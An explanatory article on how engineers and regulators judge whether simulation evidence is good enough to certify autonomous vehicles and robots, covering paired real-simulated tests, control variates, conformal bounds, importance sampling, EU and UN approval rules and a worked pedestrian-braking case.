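The simulations did not improve the bound in this example, because all 300 real tests passed and give the same bound by themselves. Simulation helps when failures are common enough to appear in both settings. Suppose that 12 of the 300 cases fail in both, none fails only in reality, and a very large number of simulations shows that p_sim is 4 per cent. The bound is then 5 per cent, compared with about 6.4 per cent from the real tests alone. For road deaths, this method would still require 275 million miles of paired driving without a death that the simulator failed to predict.

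### Correcting the simulated rate

The bound allows for the worst case. To get a best estimate, engineers can use the paired tests to measure the simulator's average error and subtract it. Suppose they run 100 paired tests with these results:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 4 | 5 |
| Passes in reality | 2 | 89 |

The system failed 9 real tests and 6 simulated ones, so the simulated failure rate is 3 percentage points too low. The engineers ran another 10,000 simulations, of which 6 per cent failed. The corrected estimate of the real failure rate is 6 + 3 = 9 per cent.

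In general, let Y be 1 for a real failure and 0 for a pass, and let S be the same for the simulated test. With n pairs and N further simulations, whose results are S′, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βSᵢ) + (β/N) Σ S′ⱼ

The weight β determines how much the estimate relies on the simulator. With β = 0 it is just the real failure rate, and with β = 1 it is the correction above. Statisticians developed the version with β = 1 under the name prediction-powered inference, to combine a few reliable measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. The version with an adjustable β is an older technique called control variates. For any fixed β, the estimate is correct on average however wrong the simulator is, because the simulated terms cancel. Its variance is

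Var(p̂) = Var(Y − βS)/n + β² Var(S)/N

With β = 1, the difference Y − S is +1 in five of the 100 pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. Dividing by 100, adding the small contribution from the 10,000 simulations and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The real tests alone give a standard error of √(0.09 × 0.91/100), or 2.9 points.

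A different weight does slightly better. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the variance that results:

β = [N/(N + n)] × Cov(Y, S)/Var(S)

Var(p̂) = [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)] × Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example ρ is 0.51 and the best weight is 0.61, which reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points. Without simulation, the engineers would have needed about 135 real tests for the same precision.

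By the variance formula, running unlimited simulations instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 2.47 to 2.46 points. A simulator whose results correlate more strongly with real tests would help more. With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of real tests needed by a quarter, 0.7 by about half, and 0.9 by about four-fifths.

These standard errors are unreliable when failures are rare. If none of the 100 pairs had disagreed, the formula with β = 1 would have given a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, as if the simulator were known to be perfect. By the 3/n rule, the rate of false confidence could still be as high as 3 per cent.

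### How many real tests researchers have saved

Luo and colleagues tried control variates on a car and on a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects, controlled by one of two learned policies. The reduction in real tests closely tracked the correlation between simulated and real results.

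| System | Paired tests | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% (807 without simulation) |
| Robot arm, first policy | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm, second policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Robot arm, second policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

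The result for the car is impressive, but it concerns the average distance to the nearest other vehicle, not a failure rate. The simulator had also reconstructed the recorded drives, so if traffic was distant in a recorded scene, it was probably distant in the simulated one too. A simulator could reproduce such differences between scenes and still predict poorly which near misses become crashes.

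Results for the robot arm's second policy show that the correlation depends on the mix of tests as well as on the simulator. One of the four starting positions was harder, both in reality and in simulation. When the researchers left it out, the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go well, and adding simulated results made the estimate less precise than using the real tests alone. The team had used the same random seed in reality and simulation, and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions, to raise the correlation in all these tests.

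For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. They write that the best version's gain in precision would otherwise have taken 38 per cent more real tests. But the variance fell by only 6 per cent, equivalent to adding about 13 tests to the original 200. The 38 per cent figure seems to leave out the pairs used to train the network.

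An interval's reliability also depends on how it is calculated. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a comparison between two simulators suggested that control-variate intervals can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies, and that this can get worse as the number of simulations grows. The paper's own intervals make no assumption about the shape of the distribution and remain valid for small samples, provided that engineers draw the tests independently from the intended conditions. They are also wider than the usual approximate intervals.

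Changing what engineers measure can reduce the number of real tests as much as simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a comparison between policies that would need 80 trials scored as pass or fail but only 18 scored on a continuous scale of progress. Progress scores are a good way to choose between policies, but they don't replace an estimate of the failure rate if the decision depends on complete success.

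### Using simulations without exact pairs

Exact pairs are often hard to obtain. To copy a real block-stacking trial into a simulator, for example, engineers need the precise position of each block, which may require a motion-tracking system. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for exact pairs by training a network to predict a test's result from a description or image of the scene. The training data can come from simulations, tests of older software or drives in another country. The estimator then uses the network's predictions in place of S, and the network's average error is measured on real tests kept out of its training.

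One experiment used 200 tests of a new driving program and 1,000 tests of each of five earlier versions. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4 per cent, about as much as 125 extra tests of the new program would have. In another experiment, using test results from the United States to help estimate a program's average planning error in Germany reduced the variance by 15 to 20 per cent. The first experiment used closed-loop simulation as a stand-in for real driving, so it shows that the statistical method works but not how well simulation predicts real driving.

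*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how to bet on real test results. To test whether the failure rate could be 10 per cent, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system will fail less often than that. With a moderate stake, each pass multiplies the money by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the bet is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. After 32 passes in a row the gambler has 21 units, so the engineers can reject a rate of 10 per cent. They repeat this for every possible rate, and the rates they can't reject form the confidence interval.

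The simulators' predictions only determine how much the gambler bets. When they predict few failures, the gambler bets more and rules out high failure rates sooner. Wrong predictions lose the gambler money and leave the interval wide, but it remains valid. It also remains valid if the engineers check the result after every test and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

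Chen and Weng report intervals that were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods, 32 per cent narrower with at most 30 real trials and 10 per cent narrower with at most ten. The average leaves out the paired method used on the robot arm. For two of the three physical robots, they had no matching simulator and used made-up distributions instead. Those results show that the betting works well but don't measure how much a physics simulator contributes.

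### Bounding the error in the next test

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past errors to bound how wrong the simulator might be in a single test, which an average correction can't do. Suppose engineers have run 99 braking tests both in the simulator and on a real car, and calculated how much further the real car travelled in each. If the next test comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 known errors.

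If that error is 3.6 metres, the engineers could require the simulated car to stop at least 3.6 metres short of the obstacle. The car in the earlier braking example, which had 1.5 metres to spare, would fail. In general, to get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, they take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They don't need to model the discrepancy or assume anything about the shape of its distribution.

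The method needs many pairs for high assurance, at least 999 for a 99.9 per cent bound. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses the largest error in N random tests as its bound. The chance that a new error exceeds this bound is at most ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 300 tests and an ε of 1 per cent, the confidence is 95 per cent, which matches the 3/n rule.

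If results vary between repeats of a scenario, the engineers know its error only roughly. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) compares the distributions of real and simulated results in each scenario and widens the bound to allow for the limited number of runs. Its guarantee falls slightly short of the nominal level, but the shortfall shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

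The 95 per cent is an average over all the tests in the population. A bound could hold in 99 per cent of tests on dry roads and only 60 per cent of tests on ice, and still average 95 per cent if ice is rare. The tests must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, so researchers usually count a whole run as one sample, as *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) does.

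Calibrating on simulated data alone breaks this condition. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tested networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. The researchers used 1,000 synthetic images to set error regions that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. On real images, the regions would have needed to be 1.2 to 13 times larger to reach 90 per cent. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) calls the same failure silent, because the regions keep a plausible size and shape and nothing in the output shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

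### Sampling rare failures

Simulations can also be too few if failures are rare enough. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in reality and q(x) their probability in the simulated tests, the estimate from M tests is

p̂_sim = (1/M) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

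Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range in one drive out of 10,000, the software fails in a fifth of those drives, and it never fails otherwise. The failure rate is 1 in 50,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no failure. If the engineers put the pedestrian in half of the simulated drives, they can expect about 100 failures. They weight each failure by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Ordinary simulation would need more than five million drives to be as precise.

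Engineers have to know where the failures are. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, in which an automatic search easily misses the third, which biases the estimate. One way to protect against this is to draw some of the tests from ordinary conditions, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If a tenth of the tests are drawn this way, no failure can have a weight above ten, which keeps one unexpected failure from dominating the estimate. These ordinary tests may still miss a small failure region.

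*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, engineers might estimate the chance that two cars come within ten metres of each other, then the chance that cars this close come within two metres, then the chance that cars within two metres collide. If each chance is one in ten, the overall chance of a collision is one in a thousand, but no stage requires simulating an event rarer than one in ten.

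Many search programs look for failures without estimating their rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a driverless lorry with a car cutting in front of it, and added errors to the car's perceived position. In 2,000 simulations with random errors, the lorry never hit the car. They then trained two programs to find errors that cause collisions, using 1,000 simulations for each. In 300 further simulations, one program caused a collision in 95 per cent of runs and the other in nine runs. Braking could still have prevented five of those nine collisions, so those five were evidence of faults in the planning software.

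Neither figure is a failure rate for the lorry, because the programs selected errors that cause collisions. Warner and colleagues also took the size of the random errors from a safety requirement instead of measuring a real sensor. Even a correctly weighted estimate would give only p_sim, and the false-confidence rate b would still have to come from real tests. The weighting also requires knowing how often the dangerous conditions occur on real roads. If close-range pedestrians are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the estimate is ten times too low.

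### Where the assumptions fail

All the paired methods assume that the pairs are a random sample of the conditions of use. Suppose a simulator understates the failure rate by 1 point in daylight and 8 points at night. If engineers run 90 of their 100 pairs by day, the average correction is 1.7 points. If customers do 40 per cent of their driving at night, the correction should be 3.8 points. The engineers can fix this by weighting the day and night pairs according to actual use, but without any night tests they can't estimate the 8-point error. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues caution that companies tend to collect data from interesting or dangerous situations, and suggest treating this as a form of importance sampling.

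If the simulated copy of a real test is slightly inexact, with an obstacle a little out of place, the correlation falls and the method saves fewer real tests, but the correction is still right on average. Bias arises when engineers prepare the paired simulations differently from the additional ones. They might rebuild the 100 paired scenes from recorded traffic but generate the other 10,000 with a program that produces easier traffic. If those 10,000 scenes fail at 3 per cent instead of 6, the corrected estimate falls from 9 to 6 per cent, although the system hasn't changed.

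Comparing the simulated failure rates in the two groups gives some protection against a mismatch between them. But with 100 pairs, the rate in the smaller group has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a difference of 3 points could be due to chance. The robot-arm study had about 120 real objects and took its additional simulated objects from a separate collection, after removing types with no real counterpart. Its guarantee therefore depends on how well that collection matches the objects the robot will handle.

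A software update can invalidate the pairs. The rate of false confidence applies only to one version of the system in one simulator, and a new camera network may fail on real images that the old one handled well. Updates also limit the use of mileage data. If a company drives 275 million miles split evenly among ten successive versions, each version has only 27.5 million miles, and the bound on its death rate is ten times higher unless the company can justify pooling the data. The *X4Val* method is safer because it uses old versions only to train the predictor and measures the correction on the new one.

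Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a test that engineers can run before the new version acts in the real world. The engineers take recordings of the current version and give more weight to those that the new version would have been more likely to produce. If the current version brakes in some situation with probability 0.3 and the new one with probability 0.6, a recording in which the car brakes counts double. The weighted average of the harm in the recordings estimates the harm that the new version would cause, and the engineers release it only if an upper bound on that average is below the limit. They use the simulator to train the new version, so simulator errors can delay approval but don't affect the guarantee.

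Each test has some chance of approving an unsafe version, and over many updates these chances add up. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide a fixed total chance of error among all future tests. In the simplest form, a total of 5 per cent gives 2.5 per cent to the first test, 0.83 to the second and 0.42 to the third, and the sum never exceeds 5 per cent however many updates follow. Later tests need more data as their shares shrink, so the full method passes a successful test's share on to the next one.

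The method suits small updates to software that chooses its actions with known probabilities. The weights multiply at every step, so if the new version is 10 per cent more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that recording gets a weight of almost 14,000. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights and train the new version to stay close to the old one. When the cap lowers a weight, the estimate of harm can be too low, making the new version look safer than it is. The method also can't evaluate an action that the current version never takes, so recordings of a car that never overtakes provide no evidence about whether the new version can overtake safely.

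## Deciding whether simulation evidence is good enough for approval

A manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless vehicle can submit simulated tests as part of its evidence. The approval authority then has to decide whether the simulator is good enough for the particular claims that depend on it. A documented judgement of this kind is called a credibility assessment. It draws on the checks on the code, the comparisons with experiment and the paired tests, and the assessor has to decide how much of each is enough.

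### Matching the evidence to the risk

The usual principle is that the evidence should grow with the risk of relying on the simulation. ASME's V&V 40 standard for medical devices (2018) divides this risk into the simulation's influence on a decision and the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Suppose a company simulates how a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, bends with each heartbeat. If the company uses the results only to choose which of five designs to test first, an error wastes laboratory time. If the simulation replaces the laboratory fatigue test, an error could leave patients with broken stents, so the same program needs much stronger evidence. Engineers who follow V&V 40 write down the question they need to answer and the simulation's role in answering it, assess the risk, and set goals for verification and validation.

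NASA wrote its simulation standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, adapts the standard's risk tables for driverless vehicles. A simulation's influence rating depends on what other evidence exists. It is "controlling" if there is no other analysis and no test data for the real system or a similar one, and "negligible" if there are ample tests of the real system in its real environment. A second scale rates consequences from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death and permanent disability. High ratings on both scales call for a full credibility assessment. For intermediate ratings, the authority decides whether one is necessary.

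The Crater calculation would have ranked high on both scales, because there was little other evidence about the damage and because the crew's lives were at stake.

The NASA standard also grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on each of several factors. For validation, level 3 means that all key outputs agree with the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 means that all outputs agree over the system's full range of operation. These grades measure how thorough the validation was, but they don't specify how closely the outputs must agree, so a simulator with a 10 per cent error and one with a 1 per cent error could both reach level 4.

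### The European rules, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a fixed area, lorries on a fixed route and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety claims, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or road. Part 4 of Annex III lists what they must document in a "simulation handbook":

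1. **Scope.** The manufacturer describes the complete toolchain (the combination of simulation tools), the objective of the tests, and the assumptions and limitations of the models. It lists the validation scenarios and the limits of their parameters. It also rates how critical each tool is, based on the possible harm and the influence of the simulated results.
2. **Management and staff.** The manufacturer keeps every version of the toolchain that it used for certification and traces each result to a version. It documents the training of the people who validate and use the simulation.
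3. **Data.** It records the measurements used for validation, shows that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and explains how it calibrated the parameters.
4. **Verification.** It tests the code and keeps numerical errors too small to affect the validation. It also searches the range of inputs for combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.
5. **Sensitivity.** It finds out which parameters affect the results most, so that it can calibrate those with particular care.
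6. **Validation.** It chooses measures such as position over time or the moment when braking starts, and compares simulated values with real ones. It may validate individual models, the sensor or vehicle system, the integrated toolchain, or several of these.
7. **Uncertainty and safety margins.** It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the models, and calculates the effect on the results. It then adds "proper safety margins" that depend on this uncertainty.

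The regulation sets no maximum error for any of these steps. The manufacturer defines the threshold for agreement between simulated and real results when it analyses its toolchain, and must justify that threshold for the objective of the test. It also chooses the safety margins. The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain.

The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them, but no choice of scenarios can guarantee this. As the falling-ball example showed, a simulator can match every short drop and be badly wrong about a long one. Ciuffo and colleagues are more realistic in their 2024 guidance. They accept that validation can't guarantee accuracy over an unlimited range, and ask manufacturers to state how far they extrapolate. They also recommend validating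 the models on different scenarios from those used for calibration.

Another passage is ambiguous. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the expertise of the manufacturer's staff "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this means the authority must form its own view. But the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's demonstration of its quality management, so the drafters may have meant the opposite, that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer.

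The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026), left the simulation requirements in Part 4 unchanged. In Annex III, it replaced a figure about turning and crossing and revised a paragraph about safety management. It also added an annex on automated valet parking, with a speed limit of 30 km/h. For valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's tests, but the manufacturer still sets the tolerance for its simulator.

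### The UN rules and the ISO specification

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two further sets of rules in June 2026, on the 24th according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country has to put it into domestic law.

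After the World Forum's vote on No. 185, the United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one fifth of those countries object. It would enter into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it.

Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The global regulation combines simulation with track and road tests to provide that evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

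Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global regulation, explains that toolchains must be credible and understood, so that people can rely on the results and know their limitations. Authorities would judge whether each test environment is suitable, and could require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. An amendment to the global regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

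These requirements rely on documents and judgement, so their effect will depend largely on how authorities interpret them. The World Forum may adopt a joint guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The May 2026 draft covered frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulations but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, introduced no new obligations.

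In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a related specification, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which covers qualifying whole virtual test environments but not validating the individual models inside them. This exclusion matters because errors in different models can cancel, as the friction and delay errors did in the simulated stop from 20 m/s. Testing the tyre model separately would have revealed the friction error.

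A manufacturer that uses the ISO specification still needs evidence for its tyre, brake and sensor models. Testing only the separate models isn't enough either, because engineers can connect accurate models incorrectly. Under the 2024 guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues, the highest credibility requires tests of both the integrated toolchain and its parts.

### Whether regulators should set a maximum error

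Ciuffo and colleagues defend the absence of fixed thresholds because they consider it "practically impossible" to set meaningful measures and limits for all the many kinds of virtual test. A camera simulator and a braking simulator, for example, produce different kinds of output.

The acceptable error also depends on the claim. If the simulated car stops five metres short of an obstacle, an error of one metre in the stopping distance makes no difference, but if it stops half a metre short, the same error could mean that the real car would hit the obstacle. A single error limit for both cases would either reject simulators that are adequate for the first or provide little protection in the second.

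A fixed threshold would do harm if regulators applied it to the wrong measure. One measure in the 2024 guidance is the correlation between simulated and real signals, where a value near 1 suggests good agreement. But if a simulated car always stopped in 80 per cent of the real distance, the correlation between the two sets of distances would be exactly 1. The guidance's formula takes the absolute value, so a simulated signal that moved in exactly the opposite direction to the real one would score 1 as well. The guidance also suggests hypothesis tests, which a bad simulator can pass if the measurements are noisy.

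This flexibility creates a conflict of interest, because the manufacturer chooses the measure, the validation scenarios, the tolerance and the safety margin, and profits if the vehicle passes. It could compare simulated and real results first and then justify a tolerance just above the largest error it found, which is the kind of attainable criterion Oreskes and colleagues warned about. The authority can reject a poor justification, but the regulation provides only for spot checks of the manufacturer's safety argument. An approval from one EU country is also valid in the others, so a manufacturer has some incentive to apply where it expects the least resistance.

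Without common limits, two authorities can reach different decisions about the same simulator, and outsiders can't easily tell which was stricter. Regulators have recognised part of this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the topics that still required agreement at a May 2026 workshop on allowing virtual tests under more vehicle rules.

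The case against a universal threshold is convincing, but it doesn't justify letting manufacturers set the tolerance after seeing the results. Regulators could require manufacturers to derive the tolerance from the safety requirement, state it in the units of the claim, and register it with the authority before the paired tests. For common, narrow tasks such as braking for a stationary obstacle, regulators could also set numerical limits. They would need to revise these limits with experience, but companies and authorities would at least start from the same figures.

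The addendum by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, takes a step in this direction by calling it crucial that the authority approve the simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them in verification for type approval. However, the addendum is voluntary, and approving a method in advance does not necessarily mean approving a tolerance.

### Physical tests and reports from the road

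Physical tests protect against some errors that a credibility assessment misses. Under the EU regulation, approval may not rest on simulation alone, and simulation may not replace the physical tests in Part 3 of Annex III. These tests include, where relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions, a pedestrian standing in the lane, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and a vehicle cutting in. The authority chooses combinations of test parameters, such as speed and target position, so the manufacturer can't restrict the tests to cases it prefers.

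It is less clear how many of these tests the authority must observe. The regulation states that the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests". Under the narrower interpretation in the 2025 addendum, the authority selects which of the required tests to conduct or witness and decides how much of this checking to do. The addendum states that the regulation takes precedence where the two conflict.

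A few physical tests are better at revealing errors in a simulator than at measuring a failure rate. If the simulator predicts a clearance of four metres and the real vehicle stops with half a metre to spare, that one test reveals a large error even though the vehicle passed. The authority should therefore ask for the simulator's prediction before each physical test and compare distances and timings as well as pass/fail results. It should also choose some cases for physical testing that the vehicle only just passes in simulation, because a small error there can change the result.

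The UN rules provide for confirmatory tests by the authority or its technical service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 under which these tests could be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Virtual tests let the assessor try scenarios that the manufacturer left out. But if the assessor runs them in the manufacturer's simulator, any missing physics will affect both sets of results in the same way.

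Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers disagreements over test results. If an assessor's test suggests that a vehicle doesn't comply, the manufacturer repeats the test. If the results agree, the manufacturer develops a remedy. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes in a test, but a single successful repeat shouldn't cancel a failure, because the success may be due to chance. Both sides need to run the case several times and count all the results.

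Some failures are too rare for any test programme to measure before approval. The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative safety target, though the manufacturer may justify a different one. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

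Evidence must therefore keep being collected after approval. EU manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay, and they must report certain other problems, such as operation outside the approved conditions, within a month. Each year they must also show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the safety assessment made before it went on sale.

These reports could also be used to test the simulator, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require manufacturers to do so. A manufacturer could reconstruct each real emergency stop in the simulator and compare the simulated stop with the real one. Emergency stops are far more common than deaths, so they would reveal a systematic error in the braking or sensor models much sooner. They would also include weather and traffic that nobody thought to test. But reports can't prevent the first accident, so they don't make up for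 weak evidence at the time of approval.

### A worked case: braking for a pedestrian

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its driverless shuttle will stop at least one metre short of a pedestrian standing in its lane. The claim covers speeds up to 15 m/s (54 km/h) and roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.6, including wet ones. The pedestrian becomes visible 32 metres ahead. The manufacturer has done most of its physical tests on dry roads and wants to rely on simulation for wet ones.

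The simulated shuttle takes 0.6 seconds to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, and travels nine metres in that time. The total stopping distance on the most slippery road covered by the claim is

d = 15 × 0.6 + 15² / (2 × 0.6 × 9.81) = 28.1 m

In the simulation, the vehicle stops 3.9 metres short of the pedestrian. The claim requires a gap of at least one metre, so the real stopping distance can exceed the simulated one by at most 2.9 metres.

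The manufacturer proposes a tolerance of 10 per cent. The relative error formula in the 2024 guidance divides by the real value, so the real stopping distance could be as long as 28.1/0.9 = 31.2 metres, which would leave a gap of only 0.8 metres. The assessor should reject this tolerance and ask for one of at most 2.9 metres.

The claim needs a full credibility assessment because a pedestrian could die if the simulation is wrong, and few physical tests cover wet roads. The assessor should ask for the following evidence.

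| EU step | Evidence for the braking claim |
|---|---|
| Scope | The speeds, friction values, lighting and rain covered by the simulation, with untested combinations marked |
| Management and staff | The versions of the simulator and driving software behind every result, and the training of the people who ran the tests |
| Data | Road friction measured on the day of each test, the brake delay measured on the production vehicle, and a list of tests used for calibration |
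| Verification | The stopping distance recalculated with half the time step, which should change by no more than a few centimetres |
| Sensitivity | The effect of each main input: reducing friction from 0.6 to 0.55 adds 1.7 metres, and another 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1.5 metres |
| Validation | Paired tests on wet roads near top speed, with predictions recorded beforehand and detection time, braking distance and verdict reported separately |
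| Uncertainty and margins | An upper bound on the error for wet roads alone, and the resulting safety margin |

Detection time needs separate validation because rain may affect the real sensors more than the simulated ones, and an error in simulated braking could offset the difference if only total stopping distance is compared.

The manufacturer submits 40 paired tests, 30 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones. In the worst case the real shuttle travelled 3.4 metres further than the simulated one, and in the next worst 1.9 metres further. If future tests have the same mix of conditions, conformal prediction gives a 95 per cent chance that the next error will be at most 1.9 metres. The manufacturer argues this is well within the 2.9-metre tolerance.

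The 3.4-metre error, however, occurred on a wet road, which is the condition the simulation is supposed to cover. The largest error in the ten wet tests exceeds the tolerance, and the chance that the next wet error will be no larger is only 91 per cent (10 out of 11). The assessor should therefore reject the simulation as evidence for wet roads at 54 km/h. To use the largest error as a 95 per cent bound, the manufacturer would need at least 19 wet tests. It should also find out whether late detection or weak braking caused the large error. If it corrects the simulator, it needs new paired tests, because it will have used the old ones for calibration.

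The dry-road claim is much stronger. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the simulated shuttle stops 8.7 metres short of the pedestrian, and no dry test had an error above 1.9 metres. The authority could accept the simulation for dry roads, subject to its own physical tests at speeds and lighting conditions of its choice.

For wet roads, the manufacturer could offer a lower speed limit instead of waiting for better evidence. At 50 km/h, the simulated shuttle stops after 24.7 metres and leaves a gap of 7.3 metres. It would still meet the one-metre requirement if the simulator's error were almost twice the largest observed. The authority should confirm this with repeated physical tests on a wet track. As a condition of approval, it could also require the manufacturer to compare every real emergency stop with a simulated reconstruction, and to run new paired tests whenever an update changes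 the sensors, the brakes or the driving software.
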